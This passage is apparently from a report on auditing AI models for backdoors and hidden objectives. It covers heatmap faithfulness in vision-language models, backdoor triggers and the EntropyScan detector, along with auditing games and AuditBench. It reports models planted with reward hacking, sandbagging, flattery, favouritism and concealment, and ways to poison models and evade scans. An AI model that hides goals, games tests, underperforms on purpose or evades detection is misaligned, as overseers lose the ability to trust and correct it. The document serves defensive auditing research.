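1. If the model has made strange errors on particular images, start with those images, whatever the access. Compute heatmaps with several attribution methods if the weights are available, or use occlusion or LIME if they aren't. Then edit the highlighted regions, with controls, and paste any suspected trigger into other images.
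2. With access to outputs only, test a list of plausible triggers by adding each one to clean images. For knee X-rays, the list could include tags, pen marks, borders and small changes to the black background. Ordinary heatmaps of clean images are a poor use of the available runs.
3. With the weights and a set of clean images, run trigger inversion for every class, and confirm each candidate on new images. An input-agnostic map is a useful addition if there are few classes. Include searches for changes to the whole image, because a search for small patches is likely to miss them.
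4. With reference models as well, compare the sizes of the recovered triggers and compute anomaly scores for heatmaps. Add weight analysis if about 50 labelled models are available or affordable.
5. With the training data, check for images whose labels don't match their contents, especially if they share an object or mark. The number may be small. Casper and colleagues altered only one training image in 3,000 for each patch trigger, which in a collection of 9,000 X-rays would be three films.

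If these tests find nothing, the auditor can report which kinds of trigger the search covered and how many planted triggers the same search found in similar models. These results alone cannot support claim 5, that the model has no backdoor. The auditor also needs evidence about who trained the model, on what data, and who could have changed it since. Reese and colleagues likewise recommend combining tests with checks on where the data and models came from, and with monitoring after deployment.

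If a test finds a working trigger, repairing the model is risky. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, because some of the backdoor may survive a repair that appears to work. The hospital would be safer with a new classifier, trained by someone it trusts on data it has checked.

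## Reading heatmaps of vision-language models

An image classifier gives one score per class, so an auditor has few outputs to explain, but a vision-language model gives a score for every word of its answer. Suppose the hospital replaces its knee classifier with a vision-language model that takes an X-ray and outputs "The joint space is narrow, which suggests osteoarthritis." The auditor still wants to know whether the hospital tag influenced the diagnosis, but now has thousands of heatmaps to choose from, and many of them don't measure influence.

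### From patches to words

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, describes the three parts of a typical model. A vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the patches of the image into vectors. A projection network converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for text, and the results are the visual tokens. The language model processes them in one sequence with the question's text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then generates the answer one token at a time. If $I$ is the image, $x$ the question and $y_t$ the $t$-th token of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

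$$p(y \mid x, I) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x, I)$$

The auditor can compute a separate heatmap for each factor in this product, and attention adds many more. An attention head computes, for each token, how much to take from every token before it. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model used in many of these studies, represents an image as 576 visual tokens, and its language model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. Each generated token therefore has 1,024 attention maps, and a 20-token answer has 20,480.

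Software usually averages the maps across heads, which can hide a cue that only one head responds to. If one head in a layer puts 64% of its attention on the tag and the other 31 put none there, the tag gets 2% in the average.

A heatmap also depends on which word of the answer it explains. Once the model has written "osteo", the next token is almost certain to be "arthritis" whatever the X-ray shows, so a heatmap for "arthritis" could be nearly blank even though the image determined the diagnosis. The auditor should make the heatmap for the first token where the answer could have been different. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) presents heatmaps for single words and for whole sentences. In its examples from LLaVA-1.5, one existing method often spreads the heat across the scene and another marks irrelevant background. The paper proposes a competing method and uses these examples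 as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

### What attention weights measure

In each head, the current token has a query vector $q$, and every token $j$ that it can attend to has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. With vectors of length $d$, the head computes

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

An attention map shows the weights $a_j$ of the visual tokens. The head uses these weights to mix the tokens' values, but the map doesn't show how large the values are or what later layers do with the mixture. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are single numbers, 0.1 and 2. They contribute 0.08 and 0.40 to the head's output, so the second token contributes five times as much as the first despite having a quarter of its weight.

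Gradient and perturbation attributions instead measure how changes to the image or its visual tokens affect the score of a chosen word. This is closer to what an audit needs, but these methods have the same weaknesses here as they do on classifiers.

When the image given to a model that writes text is altered, the model may produce a different sentence that lacks the word the heatmap explains. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) therefore keeps the original answer fixed and recomputes the probability of the same word. It tests a heatmap by removing or restoring the highest-ranked regions and recording how much that probability changes. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does the same for written reasoning, blurring the image regions in up to 20 groups and running the model again after each group. It can also replace tokens in the question,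 which an auditor needs if the cue might be in the text.

### Attention sinks

An attention map can be bright on a patch that has nothing to do with the answer. *See What You Are Told* (2025) finds that some visual tokens draw high attention whatever word the model is processing. Their internal vectors have very large values in a few dimensions, the same ones that are large for the token marking the start of a text. That start token is a well-known attention sink, a token that draws attention without carrying relevant content. A common explanation for sinks is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token contains information useful to that head.

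On a knee film, a sink could fall on an empty corner or on the tag. To find it, the auditor can compare the maps for several unrelated words, such as "the", "space" and the first token of the diagnosis. A patch that is bright in all of them is probably a sink. Subtracting the average map would remove the sink, but it would also remove a cue that influenced the entire answer, so the auditor should still paint out the patch and see whether the diagnosis changes.

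### Testing whether the maps are faithful

The evidence on attention maps is mixed, partly because researchers test different kinds of attention. *Saliency-R1* (2026) compares its own method with six others, including raw attention, Grad-CAM and attention rollout, which combines attention across successive layers. The tests used Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, and 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The new method matched or beat the others. When the researchers removed the top 5% of pixels from captioned photographs, its deletion score was 5.46% lower than the next best method's (lower is better). This margin is modest, and the method's own developers measured it.

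In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), attention passes a more demanding test. The model answered 83.8% of a visual benchmark's questions correctly. Masking the image regions with the most attention reduced its accuracy to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions reduced it only to 77.7%. The attention came from a component built to select relevant parts of the image, so the result doesn't show that the average attention of an ordinary model is equally reliable.

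Attention figures from driving models need a baseline as well. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports that its planner puts 99.94% of its attention on a grid of image features, but the grid holds 96.6% of all the tokens available. The figure for the vehicle's path is more informative, since the path covers 2.19% of the grid and gets 12.89% of the attention, about six times its share. The researchers then replaced selected features with their camera's average, recomputed the route, and concluded that the planner depends on a small set of cells along the path. The evidence for this dependence comes from the replacement test, because a planner could give those cells the same attention without using them to choose its route.

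Robot-control models provide a clearer test because researchers can count how often the robot completes its task. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenVLA and π0.5, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. On a set of long tasks, OpenVLA's brightest heatmap patch fell on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time, compared with 63% for π0.5. Someone comparing the heatmaps might conclude that OpenVLA uses the camera images more than π0.5 does.

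The researchers then blocked certain attention routes and ran the robots again. The table shows success rates, each from 200 attempts, on a set of tasks about spatial relations.

| Blocked attention | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 98.5% |
| From movements to the image | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| From movements to the text | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| Between image and text, before any movement | 0.0% | 77.0% |

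π0.5 failed completely without direct access to the image, although its attention peaks were less precise. OpenVLA still succeeded in 44% of attempts, probably because the text tokens had already taken information from the image. An attention map from the output to the visual tokens leaves out this indirect route. A knee model could pick up the tag in the same way, while the question is being processed, and the map for the diagnosis would show little heat on the tag. Shi and colleagues caution that blocking attention creates an artificial failure, which need not resemble the failures of a robot in use.

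In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built heatmaps for π0.5 by blurring random parts of the camera images 100 times, measuring how far the planned movement changed, and attributing the change to the blurred patches. To test the maps, they edited the background and checked whether larger changes in movement came with larger changes in the map. For three kinds of edit, the correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72, compared with 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention. The test somewhat favours the new maps because they are also made from changes in movement.

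A second result, which matters more for an audit, is that the robot succeeded less often when more of the strongest heat fell on irrelevant background. The correlation was −0.77 across 41 tasks and five repetitions, the strongest of the results for five cut-offs. Some of the tasks were familiar and others unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity might both lower the success rate and scatter the heat, without either causing the other. Computing the maps takes 5.18 seconds for a decision that the model makes in 0.079 seconds, and someone must mark which parts of the scene are irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues recommend the maps for analysis after the event.

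A change in a robot's next movement may not affect whether it completes the task, because the robot can correct itself. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) therefore removes the highest-ranked parts of the input, runs the whole task again from the same starting position, and records whether the robot succeeds. Rankings based on task success identified critical inputs better than rankings based on the immediate change in movement.

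Masking needs a control for vision-language models, as it did for classifiers. *See like a Robot* (2026) tests a robot model that receives a map of 3D coordinates. Hiding the robot and the target object lowered success on eight tasks. Success rates were higher when the same mask was moved to an irrelevant place (51.5%) or when the same number of scattered pixels was hidden (52.5%).

### Answers that ignore the image

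A vision-language model can answer from the text alone. It may answer yes to "Is there arthritis in this knee?" because people usually ask about knees that hurt. The attention map for that answer can still look convincing. If an attention head gives the visual tokens only 4% of its attention and half of that falls on the joint, rescaling the map to sum to one raises the joint's share from 2% to 50%.

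*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open models on driving questions with and without the image. The models had competitive accuracy but relied heavily on the text and made confident decisions even without an image. They also responded little when the researchers changed the weather in a scene, and were persistently biased towards affirming or denying. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) provides more material for this kind of test, with 20,498 questions on 19,200 frames and 17 input conditions, including corrupted images and text alone.

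Before looking at any heatmap, the auditor should test how much the model's answers depend on the images. Suppose the model answers 160 of 200 questions about knee films correctly, and 130 when the films are missing. Its accuracy with the films is 80%, and the images add at most 15 percentage points to what it could achieve from the questions alone. Removing the image may also confuse a model that has always had one, so the auditor should swap films as well, pairing each question with a film for which the correct answer is different. If only 50 of the 200 answers change, the model is mostly not using the films. A few unchanged answers are harmless when the question can be answered without looking at the film.

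If the model's answers change when the film changes, the model is using something in the film, but it could be using the tag.

The auditor also cannot rely on the model's written reasons. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) distinguishes explanations that reflect the computation behind an output from explanations that merely seem plausible to a reader. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gives an example of the second kind. It inserted five different written rationales into two driving models, AlpaMayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, on one driving scene. While the models could see the road, they planned nearly the same route whichever rationale they had, and removing the rationale made only a minor difference. If the knee model writes that the joint space is narrow, the auditor must still edit the film to find out whether the joint affected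 its output.

### Looking for a backdoor in the spread of attention

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, use attention maps in a way that doesn't require anyone to look at them. They start from the observation that planting a backdoor disturbs how the model combines image and text, even on clean images, and measure the disturbance by how concentrated the attention is. The auditor needs access to the suspect model's weights and an official, clean model of the same design as a reference model, but neither a trigger nor trigger inversion. The procedure has five steps:

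1. Run both models on 200 clean photographs of everyday scenes.
2. In the first layer of the language model, take the attention from the latest token to the visual tokens and rescale it to sum to one.
3. Compute the entropy of these weights and average it over the heads and generated tokens.
4. Express each result as a number of standard deviations from the reference model's mean.
5. Calculate the AUC for telling the suspect's deviations from the reference model's own, ignoring their direction, and flag the suspect if it is 0.8 or more.

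For weights $p_j$ on $n$ visual tokens, the Tsallis entropy is

$$H_q(p) = \frac{1}{q-1}\left(1 - \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j^q\right)$$

Ge and colleagues set $q = 2$, which makes the entropy 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. With four tokens and uniform attention, the entropy is $1 - 4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. If the weights are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is $1 - 0.9412$, or about 0.06. The result is the same whichever token has the 0.97, so you can't tell from the entropy whether the model attends to the tag or the joint.

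They tested 96 backdoored models and 96 benign ones, which they had fine-tuned with the same settings on clean data.

| Attack | Trigger | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowCast, wrong labels | Invisible change to the whole image | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 87.5% |
| ShadowCast, deceptive descriptions | Invisible change to the whole image | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.8% |
| ImgTrojan, two versions | A particular image | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100% |
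| VL-Trojan, four vision encoders | Patterns in image and text | Otter-3B | 100% |

The overall detection rate was 97.3%, with no false alarms, and a scan took about four seconds. These results are strong, but the summary figures slightly overstate them. The average detection rate for ShadowCast is about 95% in the text but 91% when calculated from the table. The F1 score of 98.5% is a plain average of precision and recall. The same formula gave 50% to a rival detector that caught none of the models in one ShadowCast setting.

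Weak backdoors are harder to detect. When 0.28% of the training samples were poisoned, ShadowCast worked on 22% of triggered inputs and the average AUC was 0.773, below the threshold. At 4.28% poisoning, it worked on 95% and the AUC was 1.000. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is reliable against severe threats, but in a hospital, a backdoor that works one time in five is already severe.

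An attacker who knows about the scan can also train the model with a penalty for abnormal entropy. The strongest penalty in the study lowered the scan's AUC from 0.906 to 0.813 and the attack's success rate from 81% to 70%. On average, the scan still flagged the attack, but only narrowly.

The test produced no false alarms, but the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 4%, even for models like those tested. Fine-tuning LLaVA on a million X-rays might shift its attention much further for harmless reasons. The auditor would have to scan benign medical models first to find out.

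### Triggers in text and image

The attacks in *BackdoorVLM* show that much of the problem lies outside the image. The benchmark covers 12 attacks and five goals, such as making the model refuse to answer, add an advertisement or ignore its safety rules. It tests backdoors planted in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mostly by poisoning about 1% of the training data. The table shows how often the trigger made the model refuse.

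| Trigger | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Small image patch | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Pattern blended into the whole image | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| Text and image together | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| The same backdoor, text part only | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| The same backdoor, image part only | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The small patch, the classic trigger for an image classifier, hardly worked at this poisoning rate, though it reached 99% on LLaVA when the rate rose to 5%. When the trigger combined text and an image, the models had learned to respond to the text and ignore the image. A heatmap of a triggered image could therefore be accurate and still show nothing unusual. To find such a trigger, the auditor has to attribute the answer to the words of the question as well as to the image patches.

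*BackdoorVLM* includes Grad-CAM heatmaps for two photographs and two image triggers. The heat concentrated on the patch trigger but spread out for the blended pattern. Two photographs are too few to give a detection rate, and the benchmark offers little support for testing defences. Its models could still be used to test *EntropyScan* more widely. *EntropyScan*'s published trials include no backdoor triggered by text alone, which was the most reliable kind in the benchmark. The two papers' results can't simply be combined. For instance, ShadowCast worked up to 95% of the time in one study and never in the other, which used it to substitute unrelated concepts.

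### Auditing the system that will run

A test result applies to the configuration that the auditor tested. Standing instructions and image preparation, for example, change the tokens that the model attends to, which can change its attention maps and its answers. Auditors should therefore test the system as it will run. For the knee model, this means getting the complete system from the supplier, with the hospital's own image preparation, standing instructions and software settings, and repeating the tests whenever any of these change.

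Software built for speed often doesn't store attention weights, so an auditor may need a modified version of the system to obtain attention maps. *VLG-Drive* recomputed the attention from recorded calls and checked that the outputs matched the originals to within about 0.00002. An auditor should make the same comparison on the audit images. If the outputs differ noticeably, the maps describe a different system from the one being audited. If the supplier offers only a hosted service that returns text, the auditor can still test it by removing, swapping and editing images, and should prefer those results to attention maps from a copy that may not match.

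## Looking for hidden objectives

An auditor can test for a shortcut or a backdoor by editing images, because each ties an output to something in the input. A hidden objective is a goal, which can produce different outputs in different situations. When an auditor finds an odd answer, it is hard to tell whether it belongs to a wider pattern.

### Which models could have one

The idea of a hidden objective adds almost nothing to an audit of the knee classifier. If the classifier scored every film from one manufacturer's scanner too high, an auditor could call this a goal or a shortcut, but the tests and the remedy would be the same. The idea becomes useful when one goal explains a model's behaviour in tasks that share no cue. This could be the case for an assistant that summarizes, compares and recommends, or for an agent that also places orders.

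Vision-language models can pick up preferences from training data that show no sign of them. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, first trained a model to pick one kind of animal, such as an otter, from pairs of pictures. That model then looked at pictures of coloured shapes, counted the shapes and wrote numbers from a range that depended on the count. The researchers used only these pictures and numbers to train a fresh copy of the original model, the biased student. A control student learned from the same pictures, but with numbers from a model that had no planted preference. Each student then chose among six pictures, one of each animal. If $R$ is the share of choices that go to the target animal, the transferred preference is

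$$\Delta = R(\text{biased student}) - R(\text{control student})$$

The largest difference was about 10 percentage points. If the control student chose otters 17% of the time, as random guessing would, the biased student would choose them 27% of the time. An auditor who checked all the student's training data would have found only shapes and numbers.

A model might choose otters more often just because it recognizes them better, so Hatami and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify the target animal when given its name. A preference for otters is very different from a goal, but the same two checks, a control model and a recognition test, are also useful when a preference has commercial consequences.

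### A model that favours one supplier

Suppose a company uses a vision-language model to read scanned bids and recommend a supplier. Training has given the model the goal of steering orders to a supplier called Norvale. For one pair of bids, the model recommends Norvale, and the auditor computes a heatmap for the first token of the name. The heatmap highlights the name in Norvale's letterhead. This isn't evidence of favouritism, because a model without that goal would also have to read the name before writing it, and its heatmap would highlight the same place.

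Looking at the prices might not help either. Suppose the model gives each bid the score

$$s = b - p$$

where $p$ is the price in thousands of pounds and $b$ is a bonus, 2 for Norvale and 0 for everyone else. An honest model has no bonus. The derivative of the score with respect to the price is −1 in both models, so an input-gradient heatmap of the price is the same. But the biased model recommends Norvale even when its bid is £1,900 higher than the rival's.

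A swap test can reveal the bonus. The auditor takes 200 pairs of bids, exchanges the suppliers' names within each pair and runs the model on both versions. If the names don't affect the model's output, it will recommend the same terms both times, and therefore Norvale in exactly 200 of the 400 runs. Suppose instead that it recommends Norvale in both versions of 64 pairs, the rival in both versions of 4, and each supplier once in the other 132. Norvale then gets 260 recommendations, or 65%.

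The auditor has to keep the layout fixed during the swap. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), which tests vision-language models as stand-ins for consumers, reports that all five of its models favoured the option labelled "A". Some also favoured products near the bottom of a shelf photograph. When the researchers turned the photographs upside down, these models favoured the products now at the bottom. If the auditor swaps only the names, a bias like this helps each supplier equally often. But if the software lists bids alphabetically, the swap also changes their order.

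The letterhead could matter too. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) found that realistic changes in presentation can substantially shift the choices of vision-language models, even when the object itself stays the same. Norvale's bid may simply look better, so the auditor should also put Norvale's design on an invented supplier's bid. A recognition test, in which the model reads out the names on all 400 pages, would rule out that it was misreading the rival's name.

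If the preference survives these controls, the auditor can report that the model relies on Norvale's name, which is claim 2. That is reason enough for the company not to use the model. But to refute claim 6, that the model has no hidden objective, the auditor needs evidence of a goal. The preference might come from training texts that praised Norvale, and it might affect only comparisons of bids. If the model also omitted Norvale's late deliveries from summaries and suggested longer contracts with Norvale than with others, a goal would be a better explanation. The auditor would need to test the same model on these other tasks, swapping the names each time.

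### How much attribution helps with a hidden rule

In the supplier example, the heatmap marks the relevant part of the page but doesn't show how the model uses it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap in language models. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten stated facts. Each copy followed its own decision tree, which used one to four of the facts.

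An auditing agent built from language models saw ten of a copy's decisions, inferred a rule and used it to predict 90 others. In some runs, it also received attribution scores for the facts, the text equivalent of a heatmap. The table gives results for copies that had learned no explanation of their rule. F1 is a score that falls when the agent misses a relevant fact or names an irrelevant one. RelP is a refinement of the gradient method.

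| Information given to the agent | F1 for naming the facts, all rules | Correct predictions, all rules | F1, four-fact rules | Correct predictions, four-fact rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 61.6% | 75.0% | 34.0% | 57.2% |
| Ten decisions and gradients | 73.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% | 58.6% |
| Ten decisions and RelP | 78.4% | 79.7% | 56.7% | 60.8% |

For the four-fact rules, RelP raised the score for naming the right facts by about 23 points but raised prediction accuracy by less than 4 points. A four-fact tree has 15 decision points, and knowing which facts appear in it doesn't reveal the thresholds or the order of the tests. Attribution still did better than the other tools that read the model's internals, none of which gave a reliable benefit.

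Later work gives some reason to doubt the comparison with those other tools. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the published models and found that training had damaged their general conversation and reasoning. They then retrained the models with a gentler method. The logit lens, one of the tools that had failed, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the tool failed partly because of the test models.

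### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants an objective in a model and another group, which doesn't know what it is, tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran a well-known example, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the training reward instead of doing the task properly, and trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four auditing teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

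This is encouraging, but four teams working on a single model can't give a reliable success rate, and the exercise can't be repeated with anyone who knows the answer. It also had no harmless decoys. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added decoys in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners produced five language models, some that deliberately underperformed in tests and others that had only odd but harmless habits. The auditors classified one of the five correctly, and two when they could also train the models. Measurements of the models' internal activity were more informative than conversation, but they also gave false alarms.

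### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with an investigator agent, a language model that questions the suspect model and uses whatever tools it has. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One was subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is similar to favouring a supplier. Others included flattery, inventing citations about AI safety and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

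They planted each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it or with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using one of two methods. The weaker method had the models imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger one also penalized answers that revealed something. With 14 behaviours, this gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

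The agent could always chat with the suspect. In most set-ups it also had one extra tool, which was either black-box, working only through the suspect's inputs and outputs, or white-box, reading or changing its internals. Three black-box tools went beyond ordinary chat:

- Prefilling fixes the first words of the suspect's answer.
- User sampling makes the suspect write the user's next message instead of its own.
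- Text completion removes the chat format and lets the suspect continue a piece of raw text.

In the scaffolded versions of these tools, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results to the agent.

The white-box tools included the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and steering. The logit lens converts a middle layer's internal vector directly into word scores, as if that layer were the last. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an internal vector into a few active features, each with a label such as "government regulation". An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. Steering adds a vector to the suspect model's internal state while it generates text, for example the difference between its states on an honest and a dishonest prompt.

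The agent made 16 runs per model with each setup. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
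| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped with only one of the four groups of models, those trained on documents with the weaker concealment method. On those models, the five tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With the stronger concealment method, they did about 4 points worse than chat alone, whichever way the behaviour had been planted.

How well text completion worked also depended heavily on how the model was trained. When Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours with documents and hid them with the weaker concealment method, the scaffolded version found 87% of them, probably because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them. When they used conversations and the stronger method, no tool raised the success rate by more than about 2 percentage points. A goal that arose by accident would have no documents describing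 it, so an auditor shouldn't expect an 87% success rate on a real product.

### Why good tools don't always help the agent

Several tools produced relevant evidence without improving the agent's success rate, a discrepancy that Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. For example, the agent never tried unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

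A tool can also distract the auditing agent. Under honesty steering, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. With summaries from Petri, the agent questioned the model it was auditing about a third as often as it did with chat alone.

In other cases, the agent had the right clue but drew no useful conclusion from it. One suspect model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, an auditor who sees a heatmap highlight a letterhead may have the right clue without knowing what to conclude from it.

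Tools did sometimes help. Chat alone identified one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 run out of 16. The sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 and the activation oracle to 14, but scaffolded prefilling and text completion each reached 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. Scaffolded user sampling, which makes the model write the user's messages, identified the flattery in 14 or 15 runs out of 16, depending on how the behaviour was planted. In those messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

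All 56 models in the benchmark have a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would flag a harmless model in a real audit. Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against Qwen3-14B, the base of the benchmark's smaller set. Only 7 showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the base model did. The main results, though, come from the larger Llama models, where Sheshadri and colleagues found every behaviour to be stronger than in the untrained model.

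### Three biases in clinical models

Wang and colleagues built test models closer to the hospital setting. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they planted one of three biases in each model's answers to written medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. They audited 163 models that had acquired the bias.

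The auditing agent started with ten of the model's answers, three of them to questions that included the patient characteristic that triggered the bias. Because a biased answer can still be medically correct, the researchers could match the model's accuracy across the different kinds of question. Without this matching, the agent might have found the bias just by studying the model's mistakes. After seeing the ten answers, the agent could write its own cases and, in some set-ups, use a white-box tool. A judge scored its conclusion from 1 to 5.

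The agent was best at finding the race bias and worst at finding the age bias. Without white-box tools, its success closely followed how often the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, which they did in 79% of biased answers for race, 44% for sex and 9% for age. White-box tools improved the scores for race, which was already the easiest bias to find, but honesty steering lowered the average for age by 0.21.

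In one age-bias model, steering did much more damage than it did on average. A case described a patient on valproic acid, but the steered answer mentioned lithium, which wasn't in the case. The agent suspected a shortcut from bipolar disorder to lithium and spent one whole run investigating it. It didn't test the patient's age in any of its three runs, and the score fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

A white-box tool called the Jacobian lens raised the score for one of the race-bias models from 3.44 to 4.44. It is a relative of the logit lens that also estimates how later layers would change the internal vector. On a question about a dose for an Asian man, the lens showed "ethnicity" near "minimal" and "smaller", and the agent correctly concluded that the model was underdosing. The model had already written in its reasoning that the patient's origin might affect his metabolism, so the tool mainly clarified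 the direction of the bias.

Without a white-box tool, the agent used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns, so a more persistent questioner might have closed some of the gap on race. The models seldom mentioned the age bias, so an auditor would do better to change the patient's age in a few hundred cases and compare the treatments.

### From a clue to a cause

Suppose an auditor of the supplier model finds an internal feature that is active whenever Norvale's name is on the page. Like the heatmap, this suggests something to test but is equally consistent with honest reading. A feature that was active only when the model favoured Norvale would be more interesting, because it would show where the model represents the preference. But networks can contain information they don't use, as with patients' race in chest X-ray models. To show that the feature matters, the auditor has to change it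 and see whether the recommendations change.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports this kind of intervention on three objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand, that the researchers had planted in two language models. They found features that were 5 to 22 times as active in answers that showed the objective as in matched answers that didn't. When they suppressed these features, the rate of the planted behaviour fell from 100% to zero, and the matched answers still showed none of it.

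This is strong causal evidence, but it starts from answers that already showed the objective. An auditor who had such answers from the supplier model would already know about Norvale. It is also unclear what the features represent. Suppressing them only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength, so they may have more to do with writing about the brand than with a goal of selling it.

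In the supplier audit, a convincing result would combine the intervention with the swap test. Suppressing the feature should bring Norvale's share down from 65% to about 50%, while the model still reads every name correctly. Suppressing random features of similar size should leave the share at 65%. Even then, the auditor would have explained the preference in only one task. To argue that the model has a goal, the auditor would need to repeat the experiment on summaries and contracts.

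### The case for relying on behaviour

These results give some support to the view that auditors should put most of their effort into testing behaviour. An objective does harm through the model's behaviour, and the three best tools in AuditBench do not access the internals of the model being audited. When the models in *Pando* had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking them for a reason produced correct predictions 81.8% of the time, compared with 79.4% for the best attribution method.

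Zhong and colleagues also warn that a white-box tool can get credit for information that a simple question would have produced. They prove a limit on what such a tool can add. Let $D$ be the observed decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. The best possible accuracy with the tool exceeds the best without it by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

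where $I$ is the information, in nats, that the tool gives about the new decision beyond everything else the auditor has. If that is 0.02 nats, the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points. If the conversation already reveals the rule, it is zero. A fair test of a heatmap or a feature detector therefore needs a comparison auditor who has the same access to the model's answers.

The argument is weaker for a model that misleads. When the *Pando* models had learned to give a false reason, asking them for their reasons lowered accuracy from 75.0%, using decisions alone, to 73.1%, while attribution still raised it. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' game also went wrong partly because they relied on conversations. Behavioural tests cover only the situations someone thinks to try, and an internal clue may suggest one nobody had considered.

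Access also complicates the comparison. Prefilling and raw text completion count as black-box methods, but they require control over the exact text that enters the model, which a supplier's chat service may not offer.

### What is missing for models that see

All of these audits used language models. No published study appears to have had blinded auditors, human or automated, search a vision-language model for a planted hidden objective. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, also notes the lack of standard benchmarks for deception in multimodal models. Claims about how well white-box tools or heatmaps would find a hidden objective in the supplier model are therefore extrapolations.

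The closest vision study, *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025), tests for reliance on visual cues. It introduces an agent and 130 object recognizers with 18 kinds of planted cue. The agent proposes a cue, generates images with and without it, checks whether the recognizer's scores differ as predicted, and revises its hypothesis if they don't. When applied to existing models, the agent found that CLIP's vision encoder recognizes teachers partly by the classroom behind them. However, each test recognizer combines an object detector with a separate cue detector that lowers the score when the cue is absent. These recognizers weren't trained to conceal the cue, and their internals differ from those of a single network that has learned it.

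*HalluProbe* (2026) detects backdoors in vision-language models by strengthening their tendency to describe things that aren't in the image, which makes the attacker's chosen output more likely to appear. An auditor could try something similar on the supplier model by blurring the names on the bids and counting how often its output names each supplier. Nobody seems to have tested this on planted preferences.

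A direct test would be to train ten copies of a document-reading model to favour a supplier across several tasks, and ten others on the same documents without the preference. Auditors who didn't know which copies were which could then test heatmaps, white-box tools and name swaps, with the same time limit for each. The copies without the preference would show how often each method leads auditors to report a preference that isn't there, which AuditBench can't measure.

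## How much heatmap evidence counts for in a safety case

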